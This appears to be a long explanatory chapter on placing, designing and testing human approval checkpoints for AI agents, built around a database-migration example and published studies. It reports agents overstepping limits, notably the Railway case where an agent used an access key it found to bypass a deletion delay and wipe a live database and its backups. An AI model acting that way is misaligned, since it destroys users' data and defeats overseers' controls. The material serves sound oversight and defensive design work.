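The migration agent can correct the sign error in its mapping and copy the balances again because the old database still exists. Two weeks after the switchover, it asks for permission to delete that database. The approver can still prevent losing the original balances by refusing, even if they misread the plan and accepted a faulty rehearsal. They don't need to know what is wrong, because refusing keeps the old database available while someone investigates.

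Refusing an action at the last checkpoint before it becomes hard to undo can prevent harm, but it is a poor way to get a better plan. Once two weeks of orders exist only in a new database, a company can't simply go back to the old one. Someone who refuses to let an agent pay a supplier keeps the money but may already have used the goods. Stopping a software release on launch day protects customers from a faulty version, but the company has already announced the date and has nothing else to release.

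Agents rarely take actions that are hard to undo. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a model classified 998,481 actions by customers' agents, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, a task with 500 actions would include about four, few enough for a person to review each properly. But the model classified each action separately, so it couldn't identify actions that do harm only in combination with earlier steps.

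### What it takes to undo something

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three conditions for reversing an action exactly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever acted must be able to restore it without another person's help, and nobody outside may have seen or acted on the change. They sort actions into five classes and suggest a policy for each. The migration examples here are additions:

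| Class | Example in the migration | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Counting the rows in a table | Act freely |
| Restorable | Editing a script whose earlier version is saved | Act, then notify |
| Compensable at a known, limited cost | Renting a server that the company can cancel for a fee | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| Hard to recover | Changing who has access to the database | Ask every time |
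| Irreversible | Deleting the only copy of the payment terms | Never act without authorisation |

Undoing an agent's action can also erase work that other people have done since. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file and someone else then edited another paragraph. Restoring the saved file removed both edits. In another experiment, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row somebody had since added to it. The database then matched its starting state exactly, so a check against that state would have passed despite the lost row.

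People can also disagree about which class a tool belongs in. Sufi reviewed 148 tools with suggestions from an AI and agreed with the project's draft label on only 75. For 67 of the others, Sufi chose a class for actions that are harder to undo. Some of the disagreements were about whether outsiders might see the change and who could reverse it. A company should therefore check the assumptions behind a "reversible" label before it drops a checkpoint.

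Undoing an agent's step may not undo its consequences. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that restoring a file on the agent's computer doesn't retract a release. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes a rollback window that marks which completed steps the system cannot reverse, so that users don't assume rolling back restores everything. Only 27 of the 435 works that *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveys include any way to roll back.

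### When every part of a request looks permitted

Suppose a user asks an agent to check some supplier invoices and send only the totals to an external auditor. The agent mistakenly copies the raw invoice rows into report.csv and later asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. Sending it would break the user's instruction, even though the agent is allowed to send email, the user has approved the auditor as a recipient, and the file name looks ordinary.

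Hossain and colleagues use this example in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* to distinguish two kinds of violation. A local violation is visible in the request itself, such as a payment to a supplier the user has ruled out. A cumulative violation is an action that looks permitted on its own but breaks the user's instructions when combined with earlier steps.

Deleting the old database is cumulative in the same way. The company asked for the deletion and the approved plan includes it, but it becomes harmful because the agent left 200 tables out of the copy several weeks earlier.

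Hossain and colleagues tested what an approver needs to see in such cases. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned each to one of four approval screens. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them on proposals that broke the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe proposals approved, of 120 | Acceptable proposals approved, of 120 | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
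| A short description of the action | 66 (55.0%) | 110 (91.7%) | 16.3 seconds |
| The description and the exact details of the call | 52 (43.3%) | 108 (90.0%) | 23.4 seconds |
| All of this, the user's instructions and a full log in time order | 39 (32.5%) | 105 (87.5%) | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 29 (24.2%) | 103 (85.8%) | 33.2 seconds |

The volunteers also refused acceptable proposals slightly more often as the screens became fuller, so some of the drop could reflect general suspicion. But the sensitivity index d′, calculated from these rates, rises from about 1.3 for the short description to about 1.8 for the consequence screen, which means the volunteers also got better at telling the two kinds of proposal apart.

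Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts, and the benefit of reorganising them is uncertain. After adjustment, the consequence screen had 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals than the log, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. The evidence that it saved time is a little stronger, with an interval from almost no saving to 11 seconds per decision.

A company that can't build the consequence screen could still copy much of what worked by showing the approver the user's instructions and the log. However, the longest task in the experiment had only 12 steps. Nobody will read a log of several thousand steps before each approval, so organising the facts probably matters more in longer tasks. Because half the proposals were bad, the volunteers also stayed more alert than approvers do in ordinary work, where approval fatigue sets in.

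### A screen that shows the consequence

The consequence screen repeats the user's restriction word for word, so the approver doesn't have to remember it. It shows the exact tool, file and recipient from the system's own records, and the system checks again if any of these change after the review. It combines the pending action and the relevant history in one statement, links that statement to the recorded events behind it, and marks any gaps in the record.

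For the invoices, the approver reads in the statement that the attachment "was built from raw invoice rows" and that sending the file would transfer it to the approved auditor. The screen doesn't label this a violation. The approver compares the statement with the words "summary totals only" a few lines above and decides.

The system assembles the statement without using the agent's account of its work. A recorder stores every call the agent makes, with its details and effects. A second program uses these events to track where each file came from. If the agent reads the files z₁ to zₖ and then writes a new file z′, the new file inherits all of their sources:

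$$L(z') \supseteq L(z_1)\cup\dots\cup L(z_k),$$

where L(z) is the set of sources behind file z. When the agent reads the raw rows and writes report.csv, the raw rows therefore join the sources of report.csv, and they stay there if the agent renames or copies the file. Before the email goes out, a monitor works out what sending it would do and compares that with the user's instructions. It returns one of three verdicts: allowed, violation, or unknown if the record is incomplete.

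This tracking is deliberately cautious. Even a file that contains only totals comes from the raw rows, because the agent has to add them up. The list of sources alone can't distinguish a file of totals from a file of raw rows, so the monitor must also consider how the agent made each one. A human approver can more simply open report.csv and see whether it contains rows or totals.

Some violations defeated the consequence screen. Where the problem depended on a link across several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe proposals with the consequence screen and 7 of 30 with the log. These numbers are small, but Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single statement may be too compressed when data passes through several files, and that a step-by-step explanation might be needed. For the final deletion, it could read:

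> I recorded which tables programs used between March 2 and 8. I classed 200 tables as unused on that basis and did not copy them. This action deletes the only copy of those 200 tables.

The volunteers always saw correct statements, but a working monitor has to find the consequences itself. Hossain and colleagues tested their monitor on 120 scripted violations and 120 acceptable actions. It flagged 107 of the violations (89.2%), missed 7, returned "unknown" for 6, and raised 5 false alerts. It found 95% of the local violations and 86% of the cumulative ones. Without its memory of earlier steps, it found only 20% of the cumulative ones.

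The monitor did well when it could block actions by itself. In runs with two small models, blocking every action it classed as a violation or unknown cut unsafe actions carried out from 52 to 6 of 120 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each model also completed four fewer of its 120 acceptable tasks. Blocking stopped many more acceptable tasks when part of the record was missing, and only 77% were completed.

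Letting people overrule the monitor would weaken it, as with Anthropic's machine reviewer. Volunteers with the consequence screen refused 58 of 80 cumulative violations (72.5%). If they made the final decision on the 86% that the monitor finds, the two together would stop only about 63%, plus any that people catch without a warning. Hossain and colleagues therefore suggest leaving clear violations to the monitor and sending people the unknown cases, with a note of the missing evidence. The approver may be able to supply it, for example by asking the finance department what a table is for.

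### Why a command doesn't show its effect

Most approval prompts show much less than this. Zhong and colleagues collected reports of file damage for *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. The uninformative prompts in those reports showed only a command, not its effect.

Some of the commands were long and hard to read. In one case, the user wanted to replace a single word in a file, and the agent asked to run a script with an error check, the replacement and a search to confirm it. The prompt included an option to stop asking about that editing tool, which would have let the agent use it to change any other file without approval.

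Short commands can be just as hard to assess. Running `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but anyone who approves it is approving whatever code that script contains. A command's effect also depends on how the computer interprets it. One agent tried to delete a file named with a tilde (~), a symbol that also stands for the user's home directory, and deleted the home directory instead. An approver who understood the agent's intention could still have approved the command that deleted the user's personal files.

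Of the cases where the outcome of the damage was known, 40% involved permanent loss (23% total and 17% partial), and another 29% took substantial effort to repair. People are more likely to report a disaster than a mistake they fixed in a minute, so the true share of permanent losses is probably lower. Still, the reports show that users often find out too late that they can't undo the damage.

### Making the action reversible

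Often the only reliable way to find out what a script does is to run it, and the user can do that safely if the results don't take effect immediately. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that keeps the agent's changes in a separate area while the agent works as if it were editing the real files. At the end, the user sees which files the agent added, changed or deleted, and accepts or discards the changes. The agent can't accept them itself.

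YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command, so the agent can see what the command did and undo it. The researchers tested this on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command had a destructive side effect, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 tasks and asked the user in the other. With it, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in 8.

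In the remaining three tasks, the agent saw the changes and considered them normal. For example, when one script copied a program's source code to a new location and deleted the original, the agent took this for part of the deployment. The real files were still intact, so a user could have rejected the changes, but the experiment doesn't show whether users would. Each project had at most 41 lines of code. After a week's work, the list of changes might be so long that the approver would have the same trouble as with any other finished phase.

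Staging also reduced interruptions. On 112 routine file tasks, the agent needed the user an average of 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it, and its success rate was about the same. The user still has to approve access to sensitive files in advance, because a snapshot can't undo an agent reading a password.

Databases and online services need their own version of this protection. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* describes what happened at Railway, a cloud hosting company, when a customer's agent deleted a live database. According to the founder's account in the AI Incident Database, the agent hit an obstacle during a routine task on a test system and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups stored with the database.

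Railway already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but only when people made them through its website. The agent found an access key on the user's computer and sent its request directly to Railway's programming interface, which deleted the volume immediately. Railway recovered the data and has since extended the delay to the programming interface and the backups. A checkpoint would not have helped unless it had also covered requests to the programming interface.

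For emails and payments, the equivalent of staging is to hold the action until everything it depends on has succeeded. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car and then emails a confirmation. The agent makes the bookings immediately because it can cancel them, perhaps for a fee, but the system holds the email. If the flight booking fails, the system cancels the hotel and the car and discards the email, so the customer doesn't receive a confirmation for a cancelled trip. In a test, the system released all 500 valid emails and none of the 500 invalid ones. *Cordon* (2026) similarly delays outside effects until the whole set of steps has passed its checks.

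Holding a confirmation email back gives an approver time to check the dates, but it only helps if someone does so. If every booking succeeds but the agent has chosen the wrong week, Atomix will send a confirmation for the wrong week, because it leaves whoever installs it to add checks that the agent's choices are right.

A spending limit caps the loss without anyone reviewing each action. Waghmare and Sufi suggest such a pre-approved budget for actions with a known cost of reversal. The limit has to apply to the total, because an agent that may spend up to $50 at a time can spend $5,000 in a hundred purchases, each of which looks permitted. Waghmare and Sufi didn't include a budget in their tests, so its effect on losses or interruptions remains unmeasured. A total limit of, say, $500 is still attractive because it holds even when no approver is available.

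### Deciding which actions to ask about

After a company has made as many actions reversible as it can, it still has to decide which actions need a person's approval. Sorting them by reversibility alone may not save approvers much attention. Waghmare and Sufi applied their reversibility classes to recordings of 1,209 ordinary agent runs and counted 1,904 points where the agent would have had to ask for approval, compared with 1,895 under a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes.

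In *SAFETY SENTRY*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) trained a small model to choose between three responses to each action: execute it, ask the user, or refuse it. Many safety filters only label actions safe or unsafe, so they treat a large payment that needs confirming the same way as password theft. Their model should ask when an important detail is missing, the target is ambiguous, the agent's authority is unclear, or nobody has checked an assumption about the current state. It should also ask before any irreversible action with a large impact, even if the user has authorised it. It should refuse actions that would be unacceptable whatever the user wanted, such as destroying audit records.

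The small model chose the right response for 91.0% of 1,436 test actions. It asked for approval on 5.05% of the actions it should have executed without asking, and executed 4.96% of those it should have asked about. Claude Opus 4.7, the best general-purpose model in the comparison, was right 72.7% of the time, but the small model had the advantage of training on thousands of examples labelled by the same rules as the test. On an email service it hadn't trained on, the small model was right 85.4% of the time, against 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.7, and asked for approval on 16.5% of the actions it should have executed without asking.

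A company can adjust how readily the model asks. Unless refusal is the most likely response, the model compares the probabilities of executing, p_E, and asking, p_A. It executes the action only if

$$\frac{p_E}{p_E+p_A}\ge\tau,$$

where τ is a threshold the company sets. Suppose p_E is 0.6 and p_A is 0.3, so the ratio is about 0.67. The thresholds that best balanced the two errors were 0.38 for a customer support system and 0.78 for a password store. The model would therefore go ahead in the support system and ask in the password store.

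When few actions need a person's approval, even low error rates can make most requests unnecessary. About a third of the test actions called for a question. If only 100 of 10,000 actions did, and the error rates stayed the same, the model would execute about 5 of those 100 without asking and would ask unnecessarily about roughly 500 of the other 9,900. At least five in six requests would then be unnecessary, and approvers would learn to click without reading. The company could raise the share of useful requests by lowering τ, but the model would then execute more actions that should have gone to a person.

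### When undo can replace approval

If an action meets the three conditions for an exact undo, and reversing it won't erase later work, asking for approval first usually adds little, and the approver's attention is more useful elsewhere. This applies to an agent's edits to its copying scripts, because the earlier versions are saved, customers never see the scripts, and the rehearsal exposes faulty ones.

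The undo must also last until someone notices the mistake. Suppose an action is bad with probability p and would cost L if nobody reversed it. If there is a probability n that someone notices in time, and reversing it then costs U, the expected loss is

$$p\,[\,nU+(1-n)L\,].$$

This example uses the earlier figures of a 2% chance that the deletion is bad and a loss of $50,000, and assumes that restoring the database costs $500. The invoicing program runs once a month, so the chance of noticing the missing payment terms within 48 hours might be 5%. The expected loss is then about $950. If the company can restore the database until after the next invoices have gone out, that chance might be 95%, and the expected loss falls to about $60 plus storage. An approver who catches 75% of bad deletions, with no undo at all, leaves an expected loss of $250, which is much better than the 48-hour delay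 but worse than the longer one.

The delay works only if the old database is switched off during it. If the database keeps running, the invoicing program may go on using it, and nobody will notice a problem until the real deletion. With the database switched off but intact, the invoices fail, somebody complains, and the administrator can restore the payment terms the same day. The approver should still check what exists only in the old copy before the final deletion, because some programs run only once a year.

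Undo can't replace approval when the harm happens at once or reaches other people. If the agent emails the raw invoice rows to the auditor, deleting the message doesn't help once the auditor has read it. Refunding a customer doesn't reverse a rent payment that bounced in the meantime. The company therefore has to get these decisions right beforehand. *When Agents Act Unwatched* argues that the harder an action is to repair, the more evidence and independent review it should have. For the email to the auditor, a second person could open the attachment before it goes out.

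## Where to place checkpoints in a long task

An approver can spend a minute opening one attachment, but can't give every step of a long task that much attention. Even a very reliable agent will probably make a mistake if the task has enough steps. If each step independently has a 99% chance of being right, a 50-step task will be free of mistakes about 60% of the time ($0.99^{50}$), and a 200-step task about 13% of the time. An approver who checks only at the end will find mistakes in about 40% of the 50-step tasks, and the agent may have built as many as 49 steps on the first one. Checking after every step would save the approver little or no work compared with doing the task alone.

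### Finding the fastest schedule

Zhou and colleagues looked for the best point between these extremes. They first watched eight people use agents for tasks such as booking a hotel and copying invoices into a spreadsheet. When something went wrong, most people checked whether the result looked right, went through the record until they found the first wrong step, and then corrected the agent. The agent then redid the work from that step onwards.

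Their model turns this routine into an expected time. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i of an N-step task, and the next check comes after step j. The expected time to finish the task correctly is

$$T[i,j]=\text{confirm}(j)+P(i,j)\,V[j]+\sum_{m=i+1}^{j}F(m)\,\bigl(\text{inspect}(m)+\text{explain}(m)+\text{redo}(m)+V[m-1]\bigr).$$

Here V[i] is the smallest T[i,k] over all possible next checks k, and V[N] is zero because the task is finished. The first term is the time to confirm the result at step j. P(i,j) is the chance that everything since the last check is right, in which case the agent carries on from j. The sum covers every step m where the first error could be, and F(m) is the chance that it is at step m. In that case, the user inspects steps i+1 to m and explains the correction, and the agent redoes steps m to j. The last term is V[m−1] because the redone work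 may also be wrong, so step m−1 is the last one the user can rely on. The formula leaves out the agent's first attempt, which takes the same time under any schedule.

In Zhou and colleagues' example, five steps have success chances of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85, and confirming, diagnosing and redoing each take one unit of time per step. The time spent explaining corrections doesn't affect the best schedule, since every error needs correcting whenever the user finds it. The calculation runs backwards from the end. Once the user has verified step 4, the only possible check is after step 5, so V[4] = 1 + 0.15(2 + V[4]), or about 1.5. Working back in the same way gives 3.22 for V[2], with the next check after step 5, and 5.48 for V[1], with the next check after step 3. From the start, the best first check comes after step 2:

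$$V[0]=1+0.49(3.22)+0.3\,(1+2+V[0])+0.21\,(2+1+5.48),$$

which gives about 7.5. The schedule is therefore to check after steps 2 and 5. If the first check shows that step 2 was wrong, the next one moves to step 3. Checking after every step would take about 9.0 units and checking only at the end about 9.7. The early check is worth making because the two weakest steps come first and everything else depends on them.

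The best placement of checkpoints depends heavily on the agent's accuracy. In simulations of a 16-step task, the best schedule had a check after nearly every step when each step was at most 70% reliable, but only one check, at the end, when each step was 99% reliable. If a few steps in the middle were much less reliable than the rest, the checks clustered there.

### What the schedule saved

Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise a simulated agent as it filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. The tasks had 8 to 16 steps. Each person did every type of task twice, once with the model's schedule and once with a single check at the end, and the agent's error came at the same point both times. The model's schedule cut the average time by 13.54%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 39 of the 48 participants (81%) preferred it. Each check also took 38% less time, because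 people only had to think about the latest steps.

The schedule saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. The agent made an error in every pair of trials the researchers compared. At the accuracy they assumed, about a third of tasks would have contained no error, and the extra checks would only have added time to those tasks. A more accurate agent would reduce the benefit further.

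The model also assumes that users recognise an error when they see it. Even in the first study, participants failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 runs. In three of these, they saw that the result was wrong but couldn't find the first mistake, partly because they expected the agent to fix it later. A missed error is especially harmful in this model because, once a check passes, the user never searches the earlier steps again. If the migration approver accepts the faulty field mapping, people will look for the cause of the wrong balances only in the later steps.

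The other important assumption is that errors only waste time. If each of the migration's six phases were 99% reliable, the model would place a single check after the last phase, which deletes the old database. Zhou and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest that future versions include mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's accuracy.

### What a checkpoint is worth

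Dropping both assumptions means putting a price on errors and allowing for reviewers who miss them or object to good work. The expected value of one checkpoint is then

$$\text{value}=q\,d\,S-(1-q)\,r\,D-c.$$

The chance that the proposal is bad is q, the catch rate is d, and S is the loss prevented by catching a bad proposal. The false rejection rate is r, D is the harm from a false rejection, and c is the cost of the review itself. This adds the harm from stopping good work to the earlier test of whether a check is worth doing.

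In the example of the final deletion, q is 2%, S is $50,000, r is 2%, D is $200 and c is $40. The $40 could cover a ten-minute review at $60 an hour plus half an hour for the approver to return to other work. Half an hour isn't excessive for difficult work. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy*, a 2026 paper, cites evidence that developers take 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an interruption when fixing bugs, and 30 to 60 minutes when working on architecture or security.

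At the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, the checkpoint is worth about $92 ($136 − $4 − $40). At 75%, it is worth about $706. It breaks even at 4.4%, so a checkpoint can be worth keeping even when the approver has very little control. At 13.6%, the company faces an expected loss of $864 from bad deletions that get through, compared with $250 at 75%. Here the company gains much more from improving the review than from adding another like it.

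For small decisions, a checkpoint can cost more than it saves. Approving a routine command might take 12 seconds, or 20 cents of the approver's time. If one such command in 1,000 does damage that costs $200 to repair, and the approver catches 13.6% of these bad commands, each check saves less than 3 cents on average.

S, the amount saved by catching a mistake, depends on the other checkpoints. If a later review would catch the same mistake, an earlier one saves only the work done between the two. Earlier reviews also lower q, the share of proposals that are bad, for later reviews. Suppose one approver catches 75% of bad deletions, so only 0.5% of the proposals that reach a second approver are bad. If the second approver also catches 75% of those, the extra review is worth about $144. But if the second approver reads the same summary and has the same blind spots, they might catch only 10%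 of the remaining errors, and the review loses about $19.

Extra checkpoints can also lower d elsewhere, because people who get repeated requests learn to click through them and have less time for careful review. In the deletion example, each percentage point of catch rate is worth $10. Ten routine prompts worth $5 each would do more harm than good if they lowered the approver's catch rate at the deletion by more than five points. The decline over a session in Anthropic's experiment was larger. A company that evaluates each new prompt separately will miss this effect and may keep adding prompts that make the whole task less safe.

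The stage with the most errors isn't always the best place for a reviewer. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) models scarce expert review across the stages of a workflow, using both the AI's error rate at each stage and the expert's chance of correcting an error there. If the agent makes mistakes in 10% of scripts and the reviewer can correct a fifth of them, review improves 2% of scripts. If it makes mistakes in 4% of field mappings and the reviewer can correct nine-tenths of them, review improves 3.6% of mappings. The model also includes the practice reviewers get, so the review that helps most today may not be the one that best maintains their skill.

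### Spacing a fixed number of reviews

Suppose the approver has time for only three reviews. *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (Luo and Ding, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, the gaps between reviews should stay the same or grow as the task goes on. The proof assumes that the agent drifts further from what the user wants the longer it works alone, and that each review takes more work than the last because the reviewer has to read everything produced so far. Reviews should come earlier because of this increasing work. Without the increase, the best gaps are nearly equal.

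One study tested six review schedules on two ten-stage tasks, using language models in place of human reviewers. Web pages, scored from 1 to 10, averaged 7.74 with early reviews (after stages 1, 3 and 6), 7.56 with evenly spaced reviews, 6.58 with late reviews (after stages 7, 8 and 9) and 4.36 with no review. Sections of research papers scored around 5 under the early, even and late schedules, though the late reviews required much more reading.

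With only ten web pages, the difference between 7.74 and 7.56 could easily be chance. There is stronger evidence that early reviews did about as well as late ones or better, and took less reading. How far this applies depends on what the approver has to reread. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, people looked only at the latest steps, so their checks didn't get steadily longer. The proof treats every stage as equally important, so it doesn't cover a task whose last stage destroys the only copy of a company's records.

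### Natural breaks and decisive choices

Many systems put their checkpoints between phases. *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking* (2026) describes an agent that improves ad ranking and stops at every stage boundary so that an engineer can approve, ask for changes or end the session. Research on interruptions gives this placement some support. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 15 professional developers an assistant that offered to improve their code during five days of ordinary work. The developers engaged with 52% of the offers that came just after they had committed a change (saved a finished piece of work to the project's history). They dismissed 62% of those that came in the middle of a task, such as just after they had declined an edit from the AI.

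Timing may not explain the whole difference, because a person who has just turned down an AI's edit may not want another suggestion from it at any time. Engagement also doesn't guarantee scrutiny, since an approver who opens every request may still accept the bad ones. But people at a natural break have less to keep in mind and lose less by stopping, which lowers c and probably raises d.

The trouble is that a phase often ends long after the choice that mattered. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how quickly information loses its value. They removed something important from an agent's instructions and supplied it later, at a fixed point in the task. On tasks using a range of online tools, they recorded how often at least one of three attempts succeeded:

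| When the missing information arrived | Missing goal | Missing input, such as which data to use |
|---|---|---|
| In the original instructions | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

Information about the goal was almost as useful 10% of the way through a task as at the start, but it had lost most of its value by 30%. Gulati and colleagues describe information about inputs as useful until about halfway, though by 30% it added only three points. Rules the agent had to follow stayed useful for longer on a set of software repairs, where supplying them at 90% still raised success from 56% to 68%. Some of these results rest on very few tasks, and the models are about a year old, so the exact percentages matter less than how early goal information loses its value.

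The researchers explain the drop by how much of the agent's work already depends on the missing information:

$$\text{value at time } t\le \text{value at the start}\times\bigl(1-C(t)\bigr),$$

where C(t) is the share of the actions so far that depend on it. In the migration, the agent decides whether a positive balance means a debt or a credit when it writes the field mapping. If 80% of its work by the end of the build relies on that decision, a correction then is worth at most a fifth of what it would have been worth at the start. The bound assumes that the agent can't undo the earlier work, so cheap undo softens it. Even so, a better checkpoint would come as soon as the agent has written the mapping and before it rewrites any programs, although the build phase has no natural break there.

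### Questions and interruptions

A company can't predict every such moment, so it could let the agent ask when it needs help. Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 sessions in which agents could ask a simulated user for the missing information. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. By those points, it was too late to ask about a missing goal.

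Newer agents may ask sooner, but they can still ask only about what they have identified as uncertain. The migration agent treats 200 tables as unused and the balances as correct, so it has no reason to ask about either. A fixed checkpoint pauses the task for human review whether or not the agent has identified any uncertainty.

Questions have an advantage over approvals because the agent can keep working while it waits. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person's attention. Each agent can search for a missing fact, ask the person, or continue with work that doesn't depend on it. Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. If there is a 60% chance that the answer is in the company's files, and a search finds an existing answer half the time, the first search has a 30% chance of success. The chance falls to 21% for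 the second search if the first fails, and to 14% for the third if both fail. An agent with plenty of other work can be better off asking early, because it loses nothing while it waits and can withdraw the question if it finds the answer first.

In 864 simulated cases, the method for coordinating these choices cut total costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three simpler rules. It assumes that every human answer is correct and that the agent knows how likely a search is to succeed, so the savings in a real office would probably be smaller. For the migration, this means the agent should send its question about balances as soon as the issue arises and build something else while it waits.

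People can also interrupt the agent when they choose. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people as they worked with a web agent on 400 short tasks. The participants stepped in to correct mistakes, get past pages the agent couldn't handle, and express preferences they hadn't mentioned. Some realized they cared about the brand of toothpaste only when they saw the agent choosing one. An agent can't easily know to ask about such a preference beforehand, and a checkpoint may come after the purchase.

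Interruptions depend on someone watching, however. Some participants stepped in early and then handed control back, some took over near the end, and others hardly intervened at all. Guo and colleagues trained a model to predict when a user would step in, and people rated agents that used it 36.8% more useful. But a model trained on users' interventions can miss the points where they should have stepped in and didn't. If nobody in the training data noticed a certain kind of error, the agent won't learn to stop for it.

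Anthropic's measurements of Claude Code from early 2026 show how people combine these methods. New users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is one stretch of work between the user's message and the agent's stop. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were for approval. The most common reason people interrupted was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%).

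Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users move from approving each action to monitoring the work. That seems plausible, but people who turn off approvals can no longer refuse an action at a prompt, so some refusals may have become interruptions. Users who disliked the agent may also have left before reaching 750 sessions. Neither rate shows how many mistakes people missed. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so most of this evidence comes from work short enough to watch.

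OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that over half of its researchers' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months involved at least one human intervention. The hours are an estimate of how long a person would need. The figure suggests that people still steer long tasks, but it doesn't show that the interventions caused the success. It also doesn't separate answers to an agent's questions from corrections that a person chose to make. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. Nobody can watch that much work continuously, so some checkpoints have to be scheduled.

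People will still want to check on the task between scheduled stops. *Calm Agent* (2026) proposes a design for people who are mostly busy with something else, in which they see the same view of the task whether they are responding to the agent's request or checking in on their own. An administrator who opens the migration out of curiosity would then see the same goal, state and controls as at a checkpoint.

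### A schedule for the migration

The database migration needs all three methods, with fixed stops for the decisions that the agent is unlikely to question. The table applies the value formula to six possible stops. The inputs for the deletion come from the earlier example, and the others are guesses. Each row uses a false rejection rate of 2% and a cost of $200 per false rejection. S is what the company saves by catching the mistake at that stop instead of later.

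| Possible stop | q | d | S | c | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the investigation: agree on the goal and how long to watch for activity | 20% | 60% | $1,000 | $15 | $102 |
| Before the build: approve the plan and the list of skipped tables | 10% | 50% | $5,000 | $70 | $176 |
| During the build: check the field mapping before the agent rewrites any programs | 5% | 75% | $8,000 | $40 | $256 |
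| After the build: review all the scripts and programs | 5% | 10% | $3,000 | $70 | −$59 |
| After the rehearsal: approve the switchover | 5% | 60% | $20,000 | $90 | $506 |
| After the next invoices have gone out: approve the deletion | 2% | 75% | $50,000 | $40 | $706 |

The company should keep five of these stops and drop the review after the build. That review comes at the most obvious phase boundary, but one person would have to read far too much, and the rehearsal that follows does no harm because it runs on a duplicate. The review would be worthwhile only if the reviewer caught at least about half of the errors. The agent can go straight from the build to the rehearsal and present both sets of test results together.

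The first stop takes only a few minutes. The administrator asks each department which jobs run less than once a week, and someone in finance mentions the invoices. The agent then watches for activity over a full month, so it doesn't list the payment terms as an unused table. If nobody mentions the invoices, the plan review is another chance to catch the problem, preferably with a different person from finance, who won't share the administrator's blind spots.

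To check the field mapping, someone who handles customer accounts runs the full-payment test on three customers, and the agent works on programs that don't use balances while it waits. Before the switchover, the administrator checks the replay of last month's payments, makes sure the old server's lease has been extended, and chooses a time that suits the business.

Between these stops, a machine reviewer handles individual commands. The agent sends a question at once if the answer could change work it is about to do, and saves other questions for the end of the day. The administrator can look in and interrupt at any time, but needs to set aside the first hour after the switchover, when returning to the old database is still easy. After that, the old database stays switched off but intact until the invoices have gone out.

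The five stops cost about $255, or a little over four hours of people's time across several weeks. Three of them come before most of the programming, when corrections take little work, and the other two come just before the steps that could do the most damage. The agent has to stop again before departing from the approved plan in a way that could have changed the decision. The catch rates are the least certain numbers in the table, and the company should replace them with measurements as soon as it can.

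## How to test whether a checkpoint works

To measure a catch rate, a company can plant seeded errors, which are known faults added to proposals to see whether the approver catches them. Waiting for the agent to make its own mistakes takes a long time, and the company can't count the ones that everyone missed. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) suggests that AI developers report the share of deliberately flawed proposals their staff override.

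### Planting faults safely

The faults should resemble the agent's own mistakes. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies keep a record of defects in AI-generated work, including whether a person reviewed the work and when the defect came to light. Defects that surfaced after approval make especially good seeds, because at least one approver has already missed them. For the migration, the company might plant four kinds of fault:

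- a false statement, such as a report of a test that the agent never ran
- excessive access, such as a command that gives the agent administrator rights
- an unwanted choice, such as a switchover on Saturday morning
- an omission, such as a needed table missing from the plan

The company inserts each fault into a copy of a sound proposal and edits the linked evidence to match. Otherwise, if the plan mentions 139 tables and the attached list still has 140, the approver may notice the mismatch without noticing what is missing. The test also needs unaltered proposals, to measure false rejections. Someone else has to check these first, or the company will count a justified rejection as a mistake.

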